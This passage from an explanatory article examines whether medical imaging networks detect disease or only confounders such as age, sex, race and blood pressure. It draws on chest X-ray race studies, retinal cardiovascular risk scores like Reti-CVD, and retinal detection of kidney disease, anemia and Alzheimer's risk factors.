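| Balanced training in small groups of random cases | 0.607 |
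| Balanced training in small groups of cases with similar diagnoses | 0.594 |

The last two rows allow a fair test of the effect of diagnosis because they differ only in how the team formed the groups. Forming groups with similar diagnoses lowered the average by only 0.013. Most of the drop from 0.662 came from balancing the groups and changing the training method. For skin, the AUC was still 0.73 in the last test.

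Skin is also the only organ with a strong candidate for a visible cause, its pigment. An earlier study by the same team traced part of the signal to the epidermis, the outer layer of skin, which contains the pigment. Chen and colleagues did not locate the signal in the new study, and they mention other possible causes, such as doctors taking samples from different parts of the body or for different reasons in different patient groups. Pigment is not an obvious explanation for the stomach and colon, which scored 0.78 and 0.76.

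### Predicting race and using it

None of these results shows that a network uses race to detect disease. To investigate this, researchers often freeze the parameters of a network trained to detect disease and train one new layer, called a probe, to predict race from the network's internal values. In the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, a probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. In Sutariya and Petersen's study, a probe reached only 0.64 on X-rays from the same Boston hospital.

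The second network had less opportunity to learn incidental cues because Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, included one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. How much information about race a diagnostic network encodes apparently depends a good deal on such choices.

A probe can also succeed even if the network has learned nothing about race. Sutariya and Petersen cite a 2023 study by Glocker and colleagues that compared diagnostic networks with a network trained only on everyday photographs. Race was about as easy to predict from either, so training on disease had added little, if any, information about race.

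Sutariya and Petersen tested whether masking everything outside the lungs, cropping the image to a box around them, or evening out the local contrast would reduce that information. The "outside" columns show results for 51,627 Stanford X-rays.

| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, outside | Disease, Boston | Disease, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
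| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evened contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

They recommend cropping because it lowered the race score at Stanford with almost no loss in detecting disease. But it made no difference in Boston, where they had trained the probe. Cropping may therefore have made the probe transfer less well to another hospital without reducing the network's information about race. The average gap between racial groups in detecting disease shrank from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford but grew slightly in Boston.

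Even a strong probe result would not show whether a model's ability to recognize race harms patients. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, although they say their own study found no new disparities. They rely partly on earlier work in which chest X-ray networks more often missed disease in Black patients. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Nature Medicine*, also concluded that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts. But Sutariya and Petersen read Glocker's results as evidence that racial shortcuts play a minor role, if any.

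Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Suppose a network gives everybody a disease score, with a standard deviation of 1 among the healthy and among the sick in each group. In group A, healthy people average 0 and sick people 2. In group B, both averages are 0.3 higher. The AUC is 0.92 in both groups, because the gap between the sick and healthy averages is the same. But if the hospital treats every score above 1 as positive, 16% of healthy people in group A get a false alarm, compared with 24% in group B. The network also detects 84% of sick people in group A and 90% in group B.

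Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine existing networks with 13 findings. Each model applied a single threshold to all patients.

| Patients | Models with a significant race gap in AUC | Models with a significant race gap in false alarms | Median gap in false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays |
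|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0 | 107 | 12 |
| Stanford | 0 | 54 | 6 |
| All hospitals together | 40 | 117 | 21 |

"Healthy" here means only that the X-ray lacks the finding in question. The last row shows how pooling exaggerates the gaps. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

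The zeros do not rule out real gaps in performance. In Boston, the median gap in AUC was 0.060, but a typical model's gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be statistically significant, even before correcting for testing many models. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

Lotfinia and colleagues' results also complicate the view that confounders explain the disparities. Sutariya and Petersen say the gaps tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and disease, but Lotfinia and colleagues say only that Glocker's adjustments reduced some of the differences in error rates. In their own data, the gap in false alarms remained significant in 88 of the 117 models when they compared patients within the same hospital, X-ray view and age band. They did not match patients on every other illness, so some of that gap may reflect real differences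 in health.

The team also found similar AUCs and different false alarm rates when it added only a simple final classifier to a network whose parameters were random numbers. A gap in false alarms can therefore arise even if the network hasn't learned to recognize race. Testing whether a shortcut contributes to the gap takes a different kind of experiment, such as Brown and colleagues' method of training networks on disease and a patient attribute together.

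A hospital can change a network's threshold without retraining it, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold separately for each patient group. Lotter reduced the gap in missed disease without using race, by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. A hospital that adopts either remedy would need to check it locally. Yang and colleagues found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere. The gap in false alarms was half as large at Stanford as in Boston.

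## Does heart risk read from the retina go beyond age, sex and blood pressure?

Heart risk read from the retina mostly reflects age, sex and blood pressure, although the largest studies find a modest predictive signal that the recorded risk factors don't explain. A network can estimate age and sex from a retinal photograph, and both strongly affect the risk of a heart attack, so it could predict heart attacks without detecting anything else about the patient's health.

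Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict from retinal photographs which UK Biobank participants would have a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, within five years of being photographed. They compared its predictions with those from individual risk factors and from SCORE, a European risk calculator.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.55 | 0.52–0.59 |
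| Sex | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 |
| BMI | 0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Age | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Retinal photograph | 0.70 | 0.65–0.74 |
| All five risk factors | 0.72 | 0.68–0.76 |
| Five risk factors and photograph | 0.73 | 0.69–0.77 |
| SCORE | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |
| SCORE and photograph | 0.72 | 0.67–0.76 |

The retinal photograph predicted events better than any single risk factor, but not better than the five combined. Adding it to those five raised the AUC by only 0.01, and adding it to SCORE brought no improvement, even though SCORE was calculated without its usual cholesterol values, which UK Biobank had not yet released. However, few test patients had an event (105 in the results table, 150 in the text), so the confidence intervals are wide and the study could easily have missed a modest contribution from the image.

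### Models with and without the image

The simplest test of whether a signal reduces to known covariates is to predict the outcome from the covariates alone. If they predict it as well as the image does, the image need not contain anything more. This doesn't prove that the network uses the covariates, because two models with the same AUC can be right about different patients. If the covariates do much worse, they can't explain the signal, as Gichoya and colleagues found for race in X-rays. Comparison with simple models is equally useful for ECG networks that estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber expels with each beat.

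The next test adds the image score to the covariates:

log-odds of an event = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × sex + b₃ × blood pressure + c × image score

The coefficient c measures how strongly the score is related to the outcome among people with the same age, sex and blood pressure. In a study of 50,000 people, c can be clearly above zero even if the score hardly improves anyone's prediction. Researchers therefore also need to report how much the AUC rises on new patients when the score is added.

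### Comparing people of the same age

Researchers can also stratify, which means measuring the score's performance separately within groups of similar people. In an invented example, a study follows 10,000 people aged 45 and 10,000 aged 65 for ten years. A network gives each retina a high or low score, but it has mostly learned to recognize older retinas, so it gives a high score to 10% of the younger people and 90% of the older ones.

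| Group | Heart attacks with a high score | Heart attacks with a low score | AUC of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 45 | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 90 of 9,000 (1.0%) | 0.51 |
| Age 65 | 990 of 9,000 (11%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Everyone | 1,002 of 10,000 (10%) | 190 of 10,000 (1.9%) | 0.68 |

In the whole group, people with a high image score have more than five times as many heart attacks as people with a low score, but among people of the same age the score is nearly useless. Age alone gives an AUC of 0.720, and adding the image score raises it to 0.723.

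Matching works similarly. Researchers pair each patient who had a heart attack with one of the same age and sex who did not, and check whether the first has the higher image score. Both methods run short of patients when there are many covariates, so researchers often settle for broad groups, such as people in their fifties. A network that can estimate age to within about three years can still distinguish a 50-year-old from a 59-year-old, so some of the effect of age remains.

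### What the covariates leave over

A stricter test is to train a network on the part of the outcome that the covariates fail to predict:

remainder = outcome − risk predicted from the covariates

The outcome is 1 for a heart attack and 0 for none, and the remainder is the outcome minus the risk predicted from the covariates. If the covariates give a man an 8% risk, his remainder is 0.92 if he has a heart attack and −0.08 if he doesn't. A network that predicts these remainders in new patients is using information that the covariate formula lacks. But that information may still be age, if risk rises with age along a curve and the formula uses a straight line. Researchers also try to isolate such a remainder with the predicted-age gap, the difference between a person's predicted and true age.

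Researchers can also subtract the covariates' influence from measurements of the image. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, list this with matching and stratifying as traditional remedies. They argue that neural networks need other methods because the networks extract their own features, and they propose training a network to learn features that don't vary with the confounder.

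All these subtractions can remove too much. If aging damages small vessels and that damage causes heart attacks, removing everything related to age also removes part of the biology researchers hoped to find.

Mediation analysis tries to account for such chains of causes by splitting a total association into two parts:

total = direct part + a × b

Here a is the change in the covariate that goes with a change in the image feature, and b is the effect of the covariate on the outcome. Suppose narrow retinal arteries go with 5 mmHg higher blood pressure, and each mmHg adds 0.02 to some measure of heart risk. The part that passes through blood pressure is 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. If the total is 0.14, blood pressure accounts for about 70% of it.

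That calculation assumes that vessel changes raise blood pressure, which then harms the heart. If high blood pressure instead narrows the arteries and separately harms the heart, it is a confounder, but the calculation still gives 70%. Researchers can't tell from this calculation which is the cause, so they need other evidence, such as which change appeared first.

### When the covariates contain errors

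Errors in the covariates usually make an image seem to add more than it does. Imagine that heart risk depends on a person's usual blood pressure and nothing else. The clinic has one reading with a cuff, which varies from day to day. The network estimates the same pressure from the retina, with errors that are as large as the cuff's but unrelated to them. If the errors vary as much as the true pressure does between people, then:

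| Information used | Share of the variation in true pressure explained |
|---|---|
| One cuff reading | 1/2 |
| Cuff reading and image | 2/3 |
| Two cuff readings on different days | 2/3 |

A retinal image that contains no information beyond blood pressure can still improve the prediction of heart attacks after adjustment for a single recorded reading. A paper could accurately report that the image adds "independent" information, even though a second cuff reading would have helped just as much. A good check is to replace the single reading with an average of many, which would remove most of the apparent gain if it came from blood pressure.

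### Networks that learn sex instead of testosterone

Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, applied several of these tests to retinal photographs of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. They reported R², the share of the variation between people that a prediction explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The network reached 0.54 for testosterone, which seems high for a prediction from a photograph of the eye.

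But men have much more testosterone than women, so a network can estimate testosterone well just by recognizing sex. A formula using only age and sex predicted it better than the photographs did. Gerrits and colleagues then trained networks on one sex at a time. To account for the smaller samples, they also trained networks on a random half of the data.

| R² for | All data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
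|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| HbA1c (blood sugar) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Diastolic pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The testosterone signal almost vanished within each sex, while age prediction was unaffected. The blood pressure result is less clear. The photographs predicted blood pressure better than the formula using age and sex, and Gerrits and colleagues conclude that the retina contains information about blood pressure beyond what age and sex provide. But their formula was linear, so if blood pressure rises faster with age in women than in men, a more flexible formula might narrow the gap.

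They also split the test patients by age. R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups but only 0.04 in people over 50, the group in which heart attacks are most common. Part of such a drop is arithmetic, because R² is lower in a group whose blood pressure varies less, even if the network's errors are equally large. For example, if the errors have a variance of 60, R² is 0.40 in a whole sample where blood pressure has a variance of 100, but 0.14 in an age group where that variance is 70. Each group had only about 150 people, so the values are imprecise.

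There is less evidence that the retina contains separate information about body fat, since age and sex alone predicted relative fat mass better than the photographs did. The networks trained on one sex could still have used age.

### Changing the confounder on purpose

Another approach is to create the confounding deliberately and measure how much the network relies on it. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, using heart ultrasound videos from two Californian health systems. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 on new Stanford patients and 0.85 at the other center, Cedars-Sinai. For race, the AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai.

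The researchers then assembled training sets in which race and sex were related to different degrees. At one extreme, every white patient was a man and every non-white patient a woman. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 depending on how strongly race was tied to sex or age. When sex or age was tied to race instead, the AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age group.

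The high AUCs for race show how a network can predict one label by detecting another, but they come from artificial samples. A network that has learned only sex can't reach 0.85 for race unless the test patients have the same imbalance. In the real Cedars-Sinai data, matching the sexes lowered the AUC for white race only from 0.59 to 0.57, so sex explains little of a signal that was already weak. Other illnesses may explain more of it, because a formula using only the patients' diagnoses reached 0.62. Duffy and colleagues suggest that most of the race prediction could come from confounders, but they did not balance the diagnoses to test this.

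### Reading calcium in the heart from the eye

Heart attacks are rare in most datasets, so some researchers train retinal networks to detect coronary artery calcium instead. Doctors already use these deposits in the heart's arteries, which are visible on a CT scan, to estimate risk. *Deep-learning-based cardiovascular risk stratification using coronary artery calcium scores* (Rim et al., 2021) used 216,152 retinal photographs from South Korea, Singapore and the UK. Its network detected the presence of calcium with an AUC of 0.742, better than any single clinical measurement. Poplin's results show that this is a much easier test than outperforming all the measurements combined.

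The team also asked whether the score improved on the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American risk calculator based on age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar factors. They divided 47,679 UK Biobank participants into three groups by retinal score. Among people the calculator placed at intermediate risk, the rate of fatal cardiovascular events was 28% higher with each step up in retinal group (hazard ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.54; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference).

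Rim and colleagues also report a continuous net reclassification index of 0.261. It measures whether adding the retinal score moves predictions in the right direction:

index = (share of people with events whose predicted risk rose − share whose risk fell) + (share of people without events whose risk fell − share whose risk rose)

A value of 0.26 can arise if predicted risk moves in the right direction for 56.5% of the people in each group and in the wrong direction for 43.5%. Even a tiny change in predicted risk counts, so the value does not mean that 26% of patients should get different treatment.

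A later version of the score, Reti-CVD, is part of a commercial product called DrNoon for CVD. Tseng, Rim and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a deep-learning-based retinal biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, tested it on 48,260 UK Biobank participants. They compared it with QRISK3, a British calculator of ten-year risk that does not use the photograph. The figures from Tseng and colleagues show how closely the retinal groups follow age and sex:

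| Retinal risk group | Average age | Men | Average risk according to QRISK3 | People with an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50.8 | 34% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 59.8 | 49% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| High | 64.4 | 69% | 10.6% | 13.3% |

QRISK3, which does not use retinal photographs, predicts rates close to those observed in the low- and moderate-risk groups. Its prediction for the high-risk group is about a fifth too low, which could mean that the photographs add information there. After adjustment for QRISK3, the retinal score still had a hazard ratio of 1.41.

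### Newer studies

The 2026 preprint *Cardiovascular Risk Stratification Using Artificial Intelligence-Derived Retinal Imaging and SCORE2* reports how the association between retinal score and cardiovascular events shrinks as covariates are added. It covers 40,727 UK Biobank participants with abnormal blood fats who took no medication for them. The table shows hazard ratios for cardiovascular events over ten years, relative to people with a low retinal score.

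| Adjusted for | Moderate score | High score | Very high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.35 | 4.05 | 6.32 |
| Age and sex | 1.42 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| Also blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and cholesterol | 1.35 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| Also kidney function and BMI | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.92 |

Age and sex account for most of the raw difference, and the other covariates account for surprisingly little. The final ratio of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.59 to 2.33) is unlikely to be due to chance. Coarse covariates are a more likely explanation, because the analysis adjusted for age in ten-year bands and the detailed results list hypertension and diabetes only as yes or no.

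In this study, the rate of events slightly more than doubled with each decade of age. If people with a very high score were on average four years older than people with a low score in the same age band, that gap alone would, by a rough calculation, produce a hazard ratio of about 1.4. Age differences within bands could therefore explain a good part of the hazard ratio of 1.92, but probably not all of it.

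Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Retinal photographs to predict life’s essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, trained another network to predict Life's Essential 8, a summary of eight health factors that include diet, sleep and blood pressure. A predicted score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10% lower risk of cardiovascular events after adjustment for the measured score. The network might have found something new. But people report their diet and sleep inaccurately, and because of this measurement error, an image that reflected only those same habits could also seem to add information.

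*Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)* (Rho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence outside UK Biobank. In a Korean study of 1,106 people, a high Reti-CVD score had a hazard ratio of 3.56 even in a model that included coronary calcium measured by CT. A score that only estimated calcium should add little once the calcium is known, so Reti-CVD presumably detects something else too, and age is the obvious candidate. Only 33 people had an event, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A separate network, tested in 2025 on 6,127 people with type 2 diabetes, predicted events about as well as the Pooled Cohort Equations and added information when combined with them and a genetic risk score.

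Rho and colleagues note that most of the evidence for Reti-CVD comes from one research group, and that the UK Biobank study set its risk-group cut-offs using the same participants it tested them on. It is also unclear what the score measures. *Waist Circumference Modifies the Association Between a Deep Learning-Derived Retinal Biomarker* (2026) describes software that analyzes the width and twisting of vessels, while Rho and colleagues describe a network that learns from the whole image without measuring vessels explicitly. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

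### New biology or a useful measurement

If a retinal score reflects only age, sex and blood pressure, researchers learn nothing new from it about how heart disease develops. They could get the same information more accurately from a questionnaire and a blood pressure cuff. It could still be scientifically interesting that the retina shows one of these factors, if that was not already known, but this would be a discovery about the retina rather than the heart.

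The same score can still be useful when a patient's other risk factor data are missing. Poplin and colleagues cite an American registry of heart patients in which fewer than 30% had all the data needed to calculate ten-year risk. Cholesterol was the main gap, and retinal networks are a poor substitute for a cholesterol test. In the Qatar data, R² was at most 0.05 for every cholesterol and blood fat measurement. The networks predict age and sex best, but these are almost never missing.

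A retinal image could more plausibly replace the blood test than improve the prediction. According to MDedge's *retinal imaging can predict cardiovascular mortality*, one research team found that adding measurements of retinal vessels to the Framingham score, an older American risk calculator, changed the prediction of heart attacks and strokes only marginally. But a formula based on age, sex, smoking, medical history and the vessel measurements did about as well as Framingham and needed no blood test. Working out how much the vessel measurements contributed would also require testing that formula without them.

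The case for a retinal score is strongest where someone is already taking the photograph, as in screening for diabetic eye disease. Rho and colleagues also see a role for it in patients whose calculated risk is close to the treatment threshold. In the UK Biobank study, people with a QRISK3 risk of 7.5% to 10% and a high retinal score had an observed risk above 10%, a common threshold for offering drugs. Korea's regulator has authorized the product, but no randomized trial has tested whether patients live longer or have fewer heart attacks when doctors use it. Rho and colleagues advise against using a low retinal score to reduce treatment for a patient whose conventional risk is high.

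## How do retinal photographs reveal kidney disease, anemia and dementia?

Retinal photographs probably reveal anemia through the color of the blood, and kidney disease through damage to small vessels. It is unclear whether networks detect the brain disease behind dementia or only risk factors such as age. As with heart risk, a photograph adds something only if it improves on predictions made from age, sex and similar facts.

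Networks fail at many other predictions from the same kind of photograph. Rim and colleagues (2020) tried to predict 47 measurements of the body, and Wu and Liu report satisfactory results only for age and sex. On patients from other ethnic groups, R² was below 0.30 for height, weight, BMI and creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The networks could not predict thyroid function, blood cell counts or C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Their average error for height was 5.5 to 7.1 cm, while guessing the average height for each person's sex would be off by only about 5 cm. The networks may therefore have learned little about height except that men are taller.

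### Kidney disease

Chronic kidney disease usually causes no symptoms until it is advanced, so doctors look for it with blood and urine tests. They use the level of creatinine in the blood to calculate the eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), which is roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. A value that stays below 60 counts as disease. So does a persistent excess of the protein albumin in the urine, which is a sign of damaged filters even when the eGFR is normal.

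The kidney filters blood through knots of capillaries, and the retina depends on similarly small vessels. High blood pressure and diabetes damage the lining of small vessels throughout the body. According to *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, arteries in the retina then narrow, veins widen, vessels twist more and some capillaries disappear. Similar damage in the kidney would explain why a network can detect kidney disease in a photograph of the eye. But if high blood pressure damages both organs, a network could also predict kidney disease just by detecting high blood pressure.

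Sabanayagam and colleagues (2020) were the first to propose detecting kidney disease from retinal photographs with deep learning, according to Wu and Liu's review *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis of Chronic Kidney Disease*. They built one model from photographs, one from clinical risk factors and one from both, and tested them on patients in China and Singapore. Wu and Liu report that adding the risk factors to the photographs raised the AUC from 0.73–0.84 to 0.81–0.86. They don't give the AUCs for the risk factors alone, so their review doesn't show how much the photographs improved the predictions.

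Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) report all three in *An AI system for the detection and incidence prediction of chronic kidney disease*. They trained, tuned and first tested their models on retinal photographs from 43,156 people in China, then tested them on two more groups. The table shows the AUCs.

| Patients | Clinical facts | Photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney disease, same source | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.930 |
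| Any kidney disease, Guangdong | 0.842 | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Any kidney disease, smartphone photographs | 0.817 | 0.870 | 0.897 |
| Early kidney disease, same source | 0.805 | 0.839 | 0.864 |
| Early kidney disease, Guangdong | 0.800 | 0.829 | 0.848 |
| Early kidney disease, smartphone photographs | 0.787 | 0.834 | 0.845 |

Models using the photographs did better than models using the clinical facts in every test, and models using both did better still. The Guangdong patients were attending annual check-ups. The smartphone photographs came from a cohort study in Tangshan that had also supplied training data, so that test shows the network works with a different camera but is weaker evidence that it works in other populations.

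Because laboratories calculate eGFR from age and sex as well as creatinine, a network that recognizes an old retina can partly predict eGFR even if it detects nothing about the kidneys. Under CKD-EPI, a widely used formula, a 70-year-old gets a value more than a fifth lower than a 30-year-old of the same sex with the same creatinine. Zhang and colleagues' network predicted eGFR with an R² of 0.51 on patients from its own source and 0.48 in Guangdong, while Rim's networks had an R² below 0.30 for creatinine on outside data. We would expect this difference if age explained a good part of the eGFR result, although the two teams studied different people.

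Detecting early kidney disease is a fairer test, because patients at that stage have a normal or nearly normal eGFR, like the healthy controls, and differ from them in having albumin in the urine. Adding photographs to the clinical facts still raised the AUC for early disease in Guangdong from 0.800 to 0.848.

That gain may partly reflect diabetes, a major cause of kidney disease. The clinical facts were age, sex, height, weight, BMI and blood pressure, but not diabetes, according to the abstract of *Deep-learning models for the detection and incidence prediction of chronic kidney disease* (2021). Zhang and colleagues also trained a network that detected type 2 diabetes with an AUC of 0.923 on data from the same source as its training data and 0.854 on data from Guangdong. It did about as well for patients without visible diabetic eye disease as for those with it. The review of kidney research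 also describes a study by Dong and colleagues that used retinal photographs to distinguish diabetic from non-diabetic kidney disease, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.99.

So the kidney network could be detecting diabetes, which a blood test detects more reliably. Researchers could check this by adding diabetes and average blood sugar to the clinical facts, or by testing the network only on people without diabetes. They would also need to average blood pressure readings from several years instead of relying on a single reading.

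Zhang and colleagues also predicted who would later develop kidney disease. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two people, the one with the higher predicted risk develops the disease first. Adding photographs to the clinical facts raised the C-index from 0.756 to 0.845 in people from the same source as the training data. In a separate group from Beijing, it rose from 0.651 to 0.719, with a wide confidence interval for the combined model (0.627 to 0.807). These people did not yet have the disease, so the network can't have relied on the effects of advanced illness or its treatment, though it could still have relied on diabetes.

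Zhang and colleagues' heat maps for kidney disease highlighted places where vessels branch or where arteries meet veins. That fits with vessel damage, but the maps were made with Integrated Gradients, a method that did worse than random in Hooker and colleagues' test. Zhang's team also says the maps offer limited insight into how the disease develops.

### Anemia

Anemia is a shortage of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells and makes blood red. In *Detecting Anemia from Retinal Fundus Images*, Mitani, Liu and colleagues (2019) predicted anemia from photographs of 57,163 UK Biobank participants, keeping a fifth of the participants for validation. The study's clinical data were ethnicity, age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, pulse, height, weight and BMI.

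| Information used | Average error in hemoglobin | AUC for anemia | AUC for moderate anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | 0.73 g/dL | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Photographs | 0.67 g/dL | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.63 g/dL | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Anemia here means less than 12 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood for women and less than 13 for men. Moderate anemia means less than 11 for either sex.

Some accounts swap the scores in the first two rows. The PubMed abstract of the published article, *Detection of anaemia from retinal fundus images via deep learning* (2019), gives the better scores to the clinical facts, and Wu and Liu's review has the same error for the photographs. The detailed results in the preprint clearly show that the clinical facts had the lower AUC, and Google's announcement, *Detecting hidden signs of anemia from the eye*, reports the same order.

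The error in g/dL is a weak measure of how well the photographs reveal anemia. Mitani and colleagues compare their error of 0.63 g/dL with 0.51 for portable devices that need a blood sample and 1.1 for those that don't. But their formula based only on clinical facts had an error of 0.73, so by this comparison it would also beat the devices that don't need blood, without measuring anything in the blood or the eye. Only 3.7% of participants had anemia, and a formula that includes a person's sex can estimate a healthy person's hemoglobin fairly well. The AUC is more informative because it depends on separating the few people with anemia from everyone else, and the photographs improved it a great deal.

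The team then masked parts of the photographs during both training and validation, so the results show how much information was left in the rest of the image. Masking the top and bottom made little difference until about 80% of the image was covered, so a horizontal stripe across the middle, which contains the macula and the optic disc, was nearly enough on its own. Masking that stripe instead reduced performance once the mask covered about 20% of the image, while a circular mask over the center, which contains the macula, had to cover about 40% to have that effect. The main structure in the stripe but outside the circle is the disc, so Mitani and colleagues concluded that details around the disc are crucial. Google later reported that several explanation methods also highlighted the disc and the vessels around it.

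Even so, masking any 10% of the image lowered the AUC by at most about 0.03, which suggests that the rest of the retina contains much of the same information. That would make sense if the signal is in the blood, since blood is everywhere in the retina.

Anemia is the easiest of the three signals to explain, because blood with less hemoglobin is paler. Doctors have long checked for it by looking at the inner eyelid, nail beds, tongue and palms, and a retinal photograph shows blood in much the same way. The network has to estimate the amount of a pigment that directly affects the image, whereas to predict kidney disease it has to infer the state of one organ from vessels in another. In Lang and colleagues' generated images of the outer eye, fainter surface vessels also raised the prediction of low hemoglobin.

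Mitani and colleagues blurred the photographs to test the simplest version of this idea, that the whole retina looks paler. Blurring keeps the overall color, so it should have little effect on performance if overall pallor is the signal. But the AUC for moderate anemia fell from 0.92 to 0.83. On the D² scale used earlier, the blurred photographs retained a little under half of the separation.

Overall pallor therefore can't be the whole explanation, but pallor inside the vessels still could be. Blurring mixes a narrow vessel's color with that of the surrounding tissue, which hides how pale the blood is. Researchers could test this without a network by measuring the color inside the vessels and on the disc in real photographs, as Narayanaswamy and colleagues did around the fovea.

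Alternatively, the network may detect damage caused by anemia. Severe anemia can cause bleeding and twisted veins in the retina, and Mitani and colleagues cite a study in which 28.3% of patients with anemia or a shortage of platelets had visible retinal disease. Color should change within minutes or hours of a change in hemoglobin, while the vessels may take weeks or months to change. Photographs taken shortly before and after a blood transfusion could therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

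Mitani and colleagues also tested whether the network could identify types of anemia, which often differ in the average size of red blood cells. The combined model predicted cell size with an R² of only 0.12, compared with 0.52 for hemoglobin. The network seems to detect low hemoglobin but not its cause, so a patient with a positive result would still need a blood test.

The researchers suggest that the method could also track changes in one patient. In 342 people photographed on two visits, the errors were correlated at 0.38, which means that some of the error is specific to the person and cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. The error in a change is still √(2 × (1 − 0.38)), or about 1.1, times the error in a single reading. A typical error of 0.7 g/dL would hide many changes that matter to a doctor.

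Screening people with diabetes is more promising, because many of them already have their retinas photographed regularly. Among 539 participants with diabetes, the combined model had an AUC of 0.89. Google also says the model performed similarly when other scientists tested it on a dataset from Asia. This is encouraging given that Rim's networks failed to predict blood cell counts. Recognizing anemia may be easier than estimating small differences between healthy people.

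### Dementia

The retina develops as part of the central nervous system, and its nerve cells send their fibers to the brain through the optic nerve. Researchers have linked Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, to thinning of this nerve fiber layer, but they usually measure the thinning on OCT scans. A fundus photograph mostly shows the vessels and the disc, which also change with age, blood pressure and diabetes. All three raise the risk of dementia, so a network could predict dementia well without detecting anything happening in the brain.

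Cheung and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease from retinal photographs in a retrospective, multicenter case-control study, which compares people who already have a diagnosis with people who don't. The two groups can differ in many ways besides the disease. If patients come from memory clinics and controls from population surveys, they may have been photographed with different cameras. People with dementia may also find it harder to hold still for a sharp photograph. Using several centers reduces the influence of any one clinic but doesn't remove a difference that occurs at all of them.

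According to Wu and Liu, Tian and colleagues used maps of the retinal vessels to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 82% accuracy. In *Color Fundus Photography and Deep Learning Applications in Alzheimer Disease*, Dumitrascu, Li and colleagues also built one of their two models around vessel maps. These maps remove the photograph's color and much of its haze but keep the effects of age and blood pressure on the vessels.

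Small samples are another difficulty. In *LAVA* (2023), which used UK Biobank, only 111 of the 1,005 people with Alzheimer's disease had retinal photographs. Tian's network detected 79% of patients, and in a sample of 100 patients that figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Samples this small also leave few people to compare after researchers match patients for age, blood pressure and diabetes.

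*Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease Risk Factors from Retinal Images via Deep Learning* (Leem et al., 2026) used 62,876 retinal photographs from 44,501 UK Biobank participants to predict 12 factors associated with the risk of Alzheimer's disease, rather than dementia itself. The first two columns show the yes-or-no and grouped labels, and the last two show the numeric ones.

| Grouped label | AUC | Numeric label | R² |
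|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.95 | Age | 0.76 |
| Household income | 0.64 | Systolic pressure | 0.33 |
| Smoking | 0.61 | Diastolic pressure | 0.27 |
| Alcohol use | 0.61 | BMI | 0.10 |
| Recurrent depression | 0.59 | HbA1c (blood sugar) | 0.09 |
| Sleeplessness | 0.57 | Age at leaving education | −0.03 |

The network again predicted age and sex far better than the other labels. Some of the weaker results could follow from these two, since retired people, for example, tend to have lower incomes. Leem and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explicitly model confounding. For most of the labels, the network did better than simple models based on 24 measurements of the vessels and optic disc, so it was using information that those measurements miss.

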